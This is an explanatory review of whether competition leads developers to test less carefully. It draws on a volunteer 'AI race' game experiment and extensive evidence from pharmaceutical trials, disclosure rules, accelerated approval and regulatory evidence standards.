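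In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated how competition could shrink sample sizes across a whole field. The simulated scientists race to be first with a statistically significant result and copy the methods of those who succeed. Scientists who insist on large samples lose races and fewer people copy them, so sample sizes can shrink without anyone deciding to lower their standards.

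Two changes in the simulation weakened the effect. The first gave more credit to scientists who finish second, as the journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* do by accepting papers on findings that a rival has just published. Tiokhin said in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* that this "is no panacea". The second change raised the cost of setting up each study, which makes a string of small, quick studies less attractive. Drug trials are expensive to set up, which may protect their sample sizes somewhat even without a rule from the regulator.

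### An AI race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked paid participants from the recruitment website Prolific to act as companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned a little more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

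A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played under one of these maximums.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, and each can expect only about 7 points when the maximum risk is 90% and 27 when it is 60%. When it is 10%, each can expect 61, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe.

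Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected players to choose Safe more often at the 90% maximum than at 60%, and they expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict how often those players chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either maximum, and their appetite for risk made no detectable difference.

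The researchers added the 10% version later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That comparison is weaker because both the timing and the mix of participants differed. About 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. If the difference is real, it may only mean that players noticed how little they lost by choosing Unsafe.

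The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the main analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had chosen Unsafe in the same round. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for general differences between pairs, the factor was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

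The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

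Every participant had a rival, so the experiment provides no comparison with people developing the technology alone. It can suggest how people behave in a race, but testing whether the race makes them less careful requires a solo group, like the one in the tile game. A setback in this game also hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster ruins everyone.

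### Scientists, volunteers and regulated companies

The students could earn up to $10 on top of a $5 fee, and the online volunteers could earn a bonus of up to £5. They decided alone, within seconds or minutes. A drug company spends months planning a trial with statisticians and lawyers, and stands to gain or lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The games are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

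Structural biologists are a closer match because they are professionals whose careers depend on the outcome. Hill and Stein say their results should hold in another field if people agree on which projects are most promising, coming second is a serious disadvantage, and more time produces better work. Drug development meets the first condition fairly well, because companies often pursue the same biological target at once. It meets the second only in part, since follow-on drugs can sell well. Whether it meets the third depends on the type of harm, because a longer trial helps more in detecting harms that take time to appear than harms that are rare.

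Structural biologists, like AI companies and unlike drug companies, have no minimum standard of testing to meet. Since 2013, they have had to run an automatic quality report before depositing an X-ray structure, but the report has no pass mark. Even when a drug company's trial meets the FDA's minimum, rushing may cause mistakes in carrying it out. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure probably caused the mistake in AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some volunteers accidentally received half doses. Several companies were racing to produce a vaccine, but people were also dying of the disease every day, so a company with no rivals would have hurried too.

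Companies may also have more to lose from poor work than academics do. Clancy describes a study by Michaël Bikard of 39 discoveries that academic and company scientists made independently at about the same time. Patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than the company's paper on the same discovery. A senior scientist at a biotechnology company told Bikard that he trusted industry research more because any error would eventually cause a drug to fail. The risk of failure gives companies a strong reason to check whether a drug works, since one that doesn't will probably fail in its pivotal trials, but a weaker reason to look for rare harms, which those trials often miss.

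## How drug firms behave when rivals are close

Companies that launch follow-on drugs, the later drugs in a class, have usually spent years competing to be first rather than copying the first drug. DiMasi and Chakravarthy, of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, examined 40 classes in which the FDA approved the first drug between 1998 and 2011. From 2005 on, 90% of follow-on drugs had entered human trials, or their developers had applied to start them, before the first drug was approved (*Drug Companies in Competitive Development Races to be First to Market*, Pharmaceutical Executive, 2015). The developers of 96% had filed for a US patent by then (*Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races*, Applied Clinical Trials).

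Rival drugs have also come to market closer together. A first-in-class drug approved between 1998 and 2004 typically had the market to itself for 4.7 years. For those approved between 2005 and 2011, the figure was 2.3 years, according to Applied Clinical Trials. A quarter of the second drugs won approval within six months of the first.

All 40 classes had at least two approved drugs, so these figures leave out drugs that never had a successful rival. Rao (2015), in *Strategic R&D Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found much less crowding in 294 disease markets between 1995 and 2008. In 52% of them, only one drug entered Phase III. Rao counted only the 15 largest companies and only each company's first drug for a disease, so some of these drugs probably had rivals from smaller companies. Even so, close rivals seem to be common for some diseases and rare for others.

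Companies can also work on the same disease without reacting to each other, because the same discovery attracts them all. In the mid-1990s, Cockburn and Henderson examined records of what companies spent on drug discovery, the research that comes before trials. By Rao's account, they found that spending was only weakly correlated across companies after they allowed for scientific opportunity. Cockburn and Henderson pointed out that this doesn't rule out racing, since each company may have set its budget in anticipation of what the others would do. *Competition and R&D Financing Decisions* (Thakor and Lo, 2015) presents a model and evidence that companies spend more on research as competition increases. The extra money could pay for larger trials or for faster ones.

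### The value of finishing first

McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* compared 492 drug launches in 131 classes between 1986 and 2012. It measured each drug's share of its class's sales ten years after the first drug in the class went on sale. On average, the first drug had more than an equal share, but this advantage often disappeared when its lead was short or the company that launched it was small.

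Under the stopping rule for a race, a rival shortens a company's testing only to the extent that finishing later reduces the company's expected share of the prize. If two drugs launched a few months apart end up with similar sales, a company loses little by spending those months on testing. But a company in the middle of its trials can't know how far apart the launches will be, and it may fear a much longer gap.

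Market shares after ten years also understate what the first company gains, because they leave out its sales while it was alone on the market and the rivals that gave up before launching anything. Rao found that companies do give up. In her data on Phase III drugs, 87% stayed in trials from one year to the next, about 8% moved on to an application for approval and 5% dropped out. Companies became less likely to continue after the FDA approved a competitor's drug and more likely to continue after it rejected one. The comparison controls for lasting differences between diseases and between companies, and the FDA's decisions are partly unpredictable. A shared scientific breakthrough is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because it would tend to produce more approvals and more continuing trials at the same time.

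Rao then used these decisions to estimate how much a rival reduces the value of a drug. In her model, a faster FDA review helps a company only when its competitors are far from launching, because it also brings a close rival's drug to market sooner. A calculation that ignores rivals can overstate the value of applying for approval by 120% to 443%. Being beaten to market therefore costs a company enough to change its decisions about the largest trials, even though a follow-on drug that does reach the market may sell nearly as well as the first.

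### Continuing or giving up

Rao measured firms quitting, which is different from testing faster or less carefully. Other studies find that firms' response depends on how crowded the market is. In *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh studied what happened when the FDA gave one company's drug a Breakthrough Therapy Designation, which marks it as a likely improvement on existing treatments. Rivals' share prices fell on the news. Rivals with drugs in Phase II for the same disease were then more likely to continue to Phase III if few other projects were under way, and less likely if many were.

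This makes sense if a company with one strong competitor can still hope to catch up, while a company with ten competitors would have to share any gains with them. In both kinds of market, projects that used one of the designated drug's technologies were more likely to continue, probably because they had less catching up to do.

Competition changes which drugs reach late trials. If companies in crowded fields abandon their weaker candidates, the remaining drugs may cause less harm even without more careful testing. Harm may instead increase if companies with a single strong rival continue developing mediocre drugs. Comparing approved drugs with and without rivals does not separate the effect of this selection from that of any change in the quality of testing.

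A rival's failure leaves more of the market for other companies, but it may also be a sign that the approach doesn't work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separated these effects by recording whether the failed drug shared a disease, a technology or both with other companies' drugs. He followed drugs in Phase II between 1997 and 2014 and compared how often companies abandoned them before and after a competitor gave up.

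| What the failed drug had in common | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own drug |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same technology | More than doubled |
| Same technology, different disease | Rose 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

The information from a competitor's failure outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. The failure of a drug based on a different technology encouraged other companies to keep developing theirs only in markets with little competition. Krieger estimates that if companies hadn't learned from each other's failures, they would have run Phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Companies with drugs in the final stage of trials reacted less to news of any kind, presumably because they already had good evidence of their own.

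This kind of learning is a safety benefit of having rivals. Suppose two companies each give 1,500 people a drug that works in the same way, and the mechanism itself causes a serious harm in 1 person in 1,000. Each company has about a 78% chance of seeing at least one case, and the chance that at least one of the two companies sees a case is 95%. But a company benefits from a case in its rival's trial only if it hears about the case.

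A study described by Cambridge Judge Business School covered more than 9,000 projects at the 15 largest drug companies over 17 years. Companies were more likely to start trials of a drug if rivals had similar drugs in their portfolios, even before those rivals had finished Phase II. Drugs chosen on these early signals were no more likely to win approval.

### Waiting for a rival's results

Two changes in US law made it easier for companies to learn from each other. A 2007 act required them to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of completing a trial. But it exempted drugs that never won approval, and the government hardly enforced it. A rule that took effect in January 2017 removed the exemption and made the reporting requirements clearer and more detailed.

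Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that companies complied more after 2017, mainly by reporting failures. The share of unsuccessful Phase II trials with results available within two years rose from 60% to 75%. Companies also slowed down. The median Phase II trial lengthened from about 700 days to about 900. After the rule, the share of Phase I trials followed within a year by another trial of the same drug fell from almost 70% to less than half.

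Cunningham and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which two companies can each pay for a trial now or wait. Waiting is attractive when the two drugs are so similar that one company's result predicts the other's. It is also attractive when competition is fierce, because a company that waits can avoid paying for a trial if its rival captures the market first. Better disclosure strengthens both motives. A rival can therefore make delay more profitable, contrary to the assumption in the racing models. Choi and colleagues' model of AI deployment allows for the same behaviour.

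A comparison of trials before and after 2017 could pick up other changes, such as the pandemic, which disrupted clinical research while many trials that began in 2018 or 2019 were still running. But the pandemic would have disrupted trials run by universities and other non-industry sponsors too. These sponsors also had to report more, and did, yet their trials showed little sign of a similar slowdown. Commercial strategy is therefore a better explanation than the pandemic or the extra reporting.

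Krieger had described drug development as a racing environment in which companies have "very little incentive to wait and see" how competitors fare. His data end in 2014, when a company could more easily keep a failed trial to itself, so its rivals had less to learn by waiting. Both accounts may be right about their own periods. If so, how much a rival speeds a company up depends partly on what the two can learn about each other.

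Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the 2007 act in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*. Universities had already begun to disclose more about their trials after 2004, when leading medical journals made registration a condition of publishing. The act should therefore have revealed the most new information about diseases where companies ran most of the trials. Hsu and colleagues found that companies working on those diseases suspended more projects and started fewer after the act. Across the industry, the likelihood of suspension rose by about 5%. Companies new to a disease reacted most, as one would expect if they had the most to learn.

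They also found that serious adverse events among patients became less frequent for drugs from companies working in those diseases. This is one of the few findings that link competitors' behaviour to later harm, and it suggests that companies learned from each other's failures and dropped dangerous drugs. It doesn't show that having more rivals makes drugs safer, because the act changed what companies knew about their rivals, not how many they had. The number of active projects also grew more slowly, which was a loss for patients.

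### Trial design and public results

Disclosure rules help only if companies follow them, and competition gives companies a reason not to. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, examined Phase II and III trials that began from 2007 and ended by 2019. Some began after the FDA had approved a competitor's drug for the same disease through priority review, its faster track for promising drugs. Kao compared these with trials in diseases where no such approval had yet occurred. Priority reviews took 226 days on average, but their length varied by months, so companies could not easily predict when a competitor's drug would be approved.

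A competitor's approval made a company 5.3 percentage points less likely to report its results within two years. The average was 41%, so this is a 13% drop, the same figure as in Kao's published version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*. Companies that did report took longer. Companies withheld results for successful drugs as well as failed ones, so they weren't only hiding bad news. Kao thinks they wanted to avoid helping rivals and to protect later patents.

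Unreported results can include harms, as when Merck held back findings about heart attacks in people taking its painkiller Vioxx. A company seeking approval must submit its trial data to the FDA, but it can often withhold results for a drug it has abandoned or from a further trial of a drug already on sale.

In the 2022 version, Kao also looked at whether companies' trials assigned patients to treatments at random, kept both doctors and patients from knowing who received what, and compared the drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. All three practices became less common after a competitor's approval, but the declines were small. Random assignment fell by 1.6%, or about one and a half percentage points from a starting level of 92%.

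Kao suggests that regulators' expectations limit how far companies can lower the quality of a trial's design, as a testing floor should. She interprets the decline as another form of secrecy, since rivals learn less from a weaker trial. Competition for patients might also make random assignment harder, though her results hold when she accounts for the number of patients enrolled. Patients may also refuse to join a trial that could give them a placebo once they can get an approved drug, but that would not explain why companies made fewer comparisons with existing treatments, which a new approval should have encouraged.

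Kao's trials began after a competitor had already won approval, so they show how companies behave when they are definitely behind, and are weaker evidence about two companies that are level. On drug quality, she found no statistically significant change in how often drugs moved on to the next phase or won approval. That is a reasonable measure of whether a drug works and is worth selling, but a drug that causes a rare harm can pass every phase.

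Rathee, Malik and Salandra (2025), in *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures*, used the same registry but reached the opposite conclusion about speed, finding that companies facing more competition reported sooner. A rise of one standard deviation in competition was associated with reporting 47 days earlier, according to Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025). These companies also made larger changes to their registered objectives, sometimes after the trial had ended, and linked their results to more favourable scientific papers.

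The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Kao's main result is about whether a company reports at all within two years, and a company could hide some trials while reporting others quickly. The University of Bath's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures* distinguishes this research on compulsory reporting from earlier work on voluntary disclosure. Companies that have to publish anyway may prefer to do so early, perhaps to signal their dominance, as Rotterdam School of Management (2025) suggests. But Kao also found longer delays among companies that did report, so the two studies still conflict on timing. Her main result is stronger evidence of cause and effect because it relies on approvals whose dates companies could not predict.

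The two studies agree about the reliability of what the public sees. Changing a trial's objectives after the fact weakens the trial, because the company can then choose whichever outcome looks good. If a company measures five unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, it has about a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result. Some changes to a registry entry are harmless corrections. The FDA receives the trial plan separately, so the people most at risk of being misled are doctors, patients and other researchers.

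### Haste and delay without a rival

Some of the studies cited on rushed drug development concern pressures that would exist without any competitor. Hermosilla (2021), in *Rushed Innovation*, studied large companies whose drugs had failed in Phase III. Such a company can fill the gap in its plans by licensing a drug from someone else, usually a small biotechnology company. Licensing normally takes most of a year or longer, because the buyer has to investigate a new technology that the seller understands far better.

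*Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (Hermosilla, 2020), a summary for people in the industry, covers about 400 failures at 20 of the world's largest drug companies between 2000 and 2015. Licensing roughly doubled in the year after a failure, and drugs licensed in that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs licensed at other times. Hermosilla points to hurried contract negotiations and perhaps weaker checks on the drugs.

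This is good evidence that haste leads to worse choices, but the haste came from a company's own setback. The damage was also mostly commercial. Companies or regulators stopped more of the rushed drugs before they reached the market, so later trials corrected at least some of the mistakes.

Extra time doesn't always make companies more cautious. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) compared the expected and actual completion dates of each phase in more than 10,000 clinical projects. The average phase finished almost a year late, and companies were less likely to abandon a drug after a longer delay. A delay one standard deviation longer reduced the chance of abandoning the drug by 4 percentage points, from a usual rate of 31%.

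Executives seem reluctant to give up on a project after spending more time on it than they planned. Guenzel and Liu found no link between delays and better drugs on any measure they checked. The reluctance was similar when they looked only at delays caused by crowded trial sites, which have nothing to do with a drug's promise. It was about twice as strong when the chief executive who had started the trial was still in charge at the end. Drugs that reached the market because of this reluctance had slightly more adverse events, but the difference was not statistically significant. A delayed trial may therefore give a company more information but make its managers less willing to act on it.

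A company can also speed up a launch without shortening any test. Ma (2025) found that drug companies launch new products sooner when a generic copy threatens one they already sell. A company normally has a reason to hold back a new drug that would take sales from its old one, and a generic competitor weakens that reason. An earlier launch in a competitive market may therefore mean that the company stopped holding the drug back.

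### Rivals and the length of trials

Shorter trials for first-in-class drugs than for follow-on drugs would be weak evidence that companies were racing. DiMasi noted that development of the first-in-class drug often began later than that of other drugs in its class, as RAPS reported. A drug that starts later and finishes first must have spent less time in development than the drugs it overtook. But the quickest company tends to finish first even when every company works at its own pace.

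Developers of follow-on drugs may already know which dose and endpoint to use, which saves time, but they may struggle to recruit patients who can now take an approved drug.

Hill and Stein found that structural biologists hurry work on their most important proteins. The evidence on whether companies do the same with their most valuable drugs is inconsistent. Dranove and Meltzer (1994), as cited in Adams and Brantner's *New Drug Development* (2003), found that drugs with higher sales had reached the market sooner. Adams and Brantner studied 3,328 drugs that entered trials from 1989 and found that those for larger markets spent longer in development. They warn against treating either pattern as cause and effect.

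Differences between diseases are larger. HIV drugs took 5.5 years on average from the start of Phase I to the market, compared with just under eight years for all drugs and almost eleven for Parkinson's disease. Many companies were competing to treat HIV, but the FDA was also speeding up its decisions and HIV trials could rely on a surrogate endpoint, so the average alone doesn't show how much of the difference was due to competition.

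A statistical model can adjust for some of these differences. Metz and co-authors estimated how long drugs spend in each of the three phases, with competition from other drugs for the same disease as one factor. But rivals can lengthen trials as well as shorten them. Companies testing drugs for one disease compete for the same patients and often the same hospitals, and Guenzel and Liu found that crowded sites cause delays. If racing saved three months and crowding added three, trial length would not change, even if companies had cut corners to save the time.

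Cunningham and colleagues come closer to measuring how nearby rivals affect trials. For each Phase II cancer trial, they counted the drugs that worked in a similar way and had finished Phase II trials but not yet reported the results. Before 2017, this number had no clear relation to how fast a trial progressed. Under the new rule, doubling it reduced the chance that a trial would finish in a given month by about a third of a percentage point, from an average of 1.8%. Doubling it was also associated with about one fewer hospital or clinic recruiting or treating patients, from an average of 13.

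By this measure, close rivals made trials longer and probably smaller, since fewer sites usually means fewer patients. A company that adds sites slowly while it waits for news isn't using the extra time to look harder for side effects. The count of rivals also includes drugs for other diseases, which compete scientifically but not for sales. None of these studies both counts a drug's rivals and follows its patients after approval, when rare and slow harms appear.

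## Smaller trials and weaker endpoints

The FDA approves new drugs on fewer pivotal trials than it did in the 1990s, and more of those trials lack a control group or measure only a surrogate endpoint. Over part of the same period, rival drugs began to reach the market closer together. If racing weakened the evidence, the evidence should be weakest for drugs whose rivals were closest behind or ahead. But researchers have mostly counted trials by year and disease, and few have counted how many rivals each drug had.

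### Pivotal trials since the 1990s

*Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) examined the 49 new treatments the FDA approved in 2020 and compared its counts with those from earlier periods. In the table, an active comparator is an existing treatment that some patients receive instead of the new drug. The first row gives shares of drugs. For 2020, the other rows give shares of trials.

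| | 1995–97 | 2015–17 | 2020 | 2020, cancer | 2020, other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more pivotal trials | 81% | 53% | 43% | 6% | 63% |
| Random assignment | 94% | 82% | 76% | 33% | 89% |
| Double-masked | 80% | 68% | 61% | 11% | 77% |
| Active comparator | 44% | 29% | 20% | 22% | 19% |

Cancer drugs account for much of the decline in random assignment and masking. In trials for other diseases, both were nearly as common in 2020 as they had been for all drugs in the mid-1990s. The number of trials and the use of active comparators fell more broadly across diseases.

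Cancer trials also rely far more on surrogates. In 2020, 94% used a surrogate as the main endpoint, compared with 30% of trials for other diseases. Across all diseases, the share of approved drugs with support from surrogates rose from 44% in 2005–12 to nearly 60% in 2015–17. It was 57% in 2020, so most of the increase happened before then.

The evidence has weakened on some measures but not all. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) found that the typical number of patients across a drug's pivotal trials barely changed between the mid-1990s and 2015–17, and that trials lasting at least six months became more common. Patient numbers and trial length matter more for detecting harm than the number of trials does.

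A second trial mainly protects against approving a drug that doesn't work. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two trials. A single trial can give the same protection if the regulator sets a much stricter threshold.

The trend has continued in more recent counts. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of drugs approved in 2024 had a single supporting trial, and that the share with three or more fell from 59% in 2016 to 6% in 2024. The 59% figure looks too high, since the earlier count found that only 53% of approvals in 2015–17 had at least two pivotal trials. The difference is probably because Narayan and colleagues also counted closely related studies that the FDA cited in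 its reasoning.

A similar change has occurred in Canada. According to *Quality and quantity of data used by Health Canada*, the median number of pivotal trials per drug fell from two in 2012–15 to one in 2019–22. Phase II trials, which are usually smaller and earlier, rose from 5% of pivotal trials to 16%.

### Approval before the benefit is confirmed

Of the 49 drugs in 2020, 12 received accelerated approval, a pathway the FDA created in 1992. A company tests its drug in a trial that measures a surrogate, often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The FDA can approve the drug if the disease is serious, patients lack a good treatment and the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company may then sell the drug but has to run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if that trial succeeds, and can withdraw approval for that use if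 it fails.

In June 2020, the FDA approved Zepzelca for patients with small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Doctors had been able to prescribe it for that use for more than six years. Zepzelca remains on the market as part of a maintenance treatment that the FDA approved separately in 2025.

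*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had been converted to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

The trials behind the 102 converted approvals were small, with a median of 143 patients, and 69% were single-arm trials, in which everyone takes the drug. If a drug causes a serious harm in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial of 143 people has about a 13% chance of including a case. Other studies of the same drug may add patients. Single-arm trials also make it hard to tell a side effect from a symptom of the disease.

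Regular approval does not always mean a drug extends life. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit, although some drugs may help patients in other ways. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 27 had evidence of longer survival, 30 had none, and 33 had an unknown effect on survival.

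Accelerated approval has also brought patients important drugs about three years sooner. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* cites pembrolizumab, now an essential treatment for melanoma and lung cancer. The disagreement is mostly about how long patients should take a drug before its maker confirms that it helps them.

Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Drugs with a boxed warning took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for drugs without one, so patients taking the drugs with the most serious known risks waited longer to learn whether those drugs helped.

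In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or by a set date. The same law made companies report progress twice a year and simplified the procedure for withdrawing an approval. But *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, published in 2026, found that 18 of 67 US approvals still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials. Some of these approvals probably predate the law, so it is too early to judge its effect.

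Many surrogate-based approvals don't carry this obligation. *Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals* looked at cancer approvals between 2018 and 2023 under a programme that lets the FDA start reviewing results early. Of 61 regular approvals, 33 relied only on surrogates, and the FDA required a later study of effectiveness for one of those 33.

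### Testing after approval

A race to market ends at approval, so a company has less reason to hurry its confirmatory trial after that. It already has sales, and a failed trial could end them. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might not receive a drug their doctor can already prescribe. Tibau and colleagues did not count competitors, so it is unclear whether companies with close rivals finish these trials later.

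Required safety studies can run late too. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its experts objected that the safety data were limited. It ordered the manufacturer to run a further safety study of 300 patients, which was supposed to examine liver damage among other harms. By late 2025 the study had enrolled 21, according to Hilzenrath (2026) in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

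When the FDA doesn't require new studies of a drug it has approved, companies mostly test the drug in other diseases. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam et al., 2019) examined 37 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 without asking for new clinical studies. Companies later registered 600 trials of these drugs, but only 12% tested only the approved use. About 60% tested the drug in a different disease, where success could bring in new customers. Those trials may still reveal side effects, but their median size was 44 participants.

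Accelerated approval gives companies another reason to race. A drug qualifies only if it meets a need that existing treatments don't, so once one company confirms its drug's benefit, rival drugs may no longer qualify. Their makers would then have to run larger trials before selling them. The first two cancer drugs to target KRAS, a protein that drives many tumours, entered the market through accelerated approval.

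### The patent clock

A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and trials use up part of that time. US law restores some of it, up to five years, but a company can still lose years of protected sales, whether or not it has a rival.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked whether this steers cancer research towards drugs that companies can test quickly. A trial that measures survival takes longer when patients live longer. They cite one trial in metastatic prostate cancer that followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and another in localised prostate cancer that followed patients for 9.1 years.

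Budish and colleagues found that companies ran far fewer trials for cancers with long survival times. Patients who live longer might need new drugs less, so they made two further comparisons. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded trials, whose sponsors have less to gain from a patent. It was absent in blood cancers such as leukaemia, where the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints and a trial can be short even if patients live for many years. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

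A company with a guaranteed monopoly would also neglect slow projects. In Budish and colleagues' model, the company does this because its patent is running out or because its managers and investors are too impatient. Competition may add to the pressure, but the study didn't count rivals, so it can't show how much. The researchers also measured which drugs companies chose to develop, not how thoroughly companies tested each one.

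Their results also complicate the case against surrogates. A weaker endpoint leaves doctors less certain about each drug, but in blood cancers it seems to have encouraged research that companies would otherwise have avoided. That trade is better when the surrogate predicts survival well. Mitra-Majumdar and colleagues cite research on breast cancer in which five commonly used surrogates were only weakly related to survival.

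### Drugs that come second

A study of cancer drugs in Australia comes closer to measuring rivalry. Gao, Laka and Merlin (2023), in *Is the quality of evidence in health technology assessment deteriorating over time?*, reviewed 214 applications for government subsidies between 2005 and 2020. They recorded whether each drug was the second of its kind to reach the market, and 23 were.

The clearest difference was in how companies compared their drugs with existing treatments. In a direct comparison, patients in the same trial get either the new drug or the existing one. In an indirect comparison, analysts estimate which drug is better from separate trials of each, perhaps against the same chemotherapy. The estimate can be misleading if the patients in the two trials differed.

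Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 23 applications for drugs that were second to market relied on an indirect comparison, compared with 62 of the other 191 (odds ratio 5.9, 95% confidence interval 2.3 to 17.0). For applications between 2014 and 2020, the odds ratio was 12.8, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few drugs (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 84.8).

This could happen without any company cutting corners. When two companies develop similar drugs at the same time, neither can compare its drug with the other's, because neither drug has been approved yet. By the time the first drug is on sale, the second has finished or nearly finished its pivotal trial. A new trial comparing them would take years, and the Australian committee will accept an indirect comparison. Close races therefore leave doctors knowing less about which drug is better, even if each trial is well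 designed.

Coming second made no clear difference to whether a drug relied on a single-arm or observational study, a measure closer to the quality of the trial itself. Drugs that came second had 0.6 times the odds of doing so, with an interval from 0.09 to 2.23. That result rests on two drugs, so it can't rule out an effect in either direction. None of these odds ratios adjusts for other differences between the drugs. The comparison group also includes both the first drugs to finish in close races and drugs that never had a rival, so the study compares finishing positions more than it compares racing with working alone.

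Gao and colleagues conclude that evidence has deteriorated, based only on risk of bias. They estimate that the odds of a head-to-head trial having a moderate, high or unclear risk of bias rose by 30% a year from 2014, but the increase was not quite statistically significant, and the method for rating bias changed in 2016. They found no trend in sample size, study design or the use of indirect comparisons.

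### Results near the threshold

A company can also make a trial look better than it was by adjusting the analysis or leaving out disappointing outcomes. If companies do this, unusually many results should fall just past the threshold for statistical significance. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) looked for this pattern in Phase II and III trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov.

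Phase III results from smaller companies showed a suspicious jump at the significance threshold, but large companies' results did not. Phase III trials also produced significant results more often than Phase II trials. Some of that difference is expected, because companies tend to continue only with drugs that did well in Phase II. Adda and colleagues estimated that this selection explained almost all of the difference for large companies but only part of it for small ones.

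Bobtcheff and colleagues' model of scientific races predicts that the weaker competitor does less mature work, and small drug companies roughly fit that description. But a small company may depend on a single drug and have little money left, which would tempt it to improve a borderline result even without a rival. Large companies may also have more to lose if regulators stop trusting them. Adda and colleagues compared companies by size, and nobody has shown that the jump is larger where competition is closer.

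The pattern is more worrying when approval depends on one trial, because a company that had nudged the result just enough to pass would not need a second trial to succeed.

### Explaining the decline

Regulators' willingness to accept less evidence has the clearest history. In 1997 Congress codified the FDA's practice of sometimes accepting a single trial. In 2012 it encouraged "fewer, smaller, and shorter" trials, and in 2016 it told the agency to explain how companies could use new trial designs. The one-trial default of 2026 goes further. BioPharma Dive describes it as building on accelerated approval, in which one trial supports approval and further evidence comes later.

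The timing alone doesn't prove that these changes caused the decline, and Narayan and colleagues say their data cannot settle the question. The similar decline in Canada doesn't settle it either. Something other than US law might have caused both declines, but companies often submit the same trials to several regulators, so a change in US law can also affect the trials that Canadian regulators receive.

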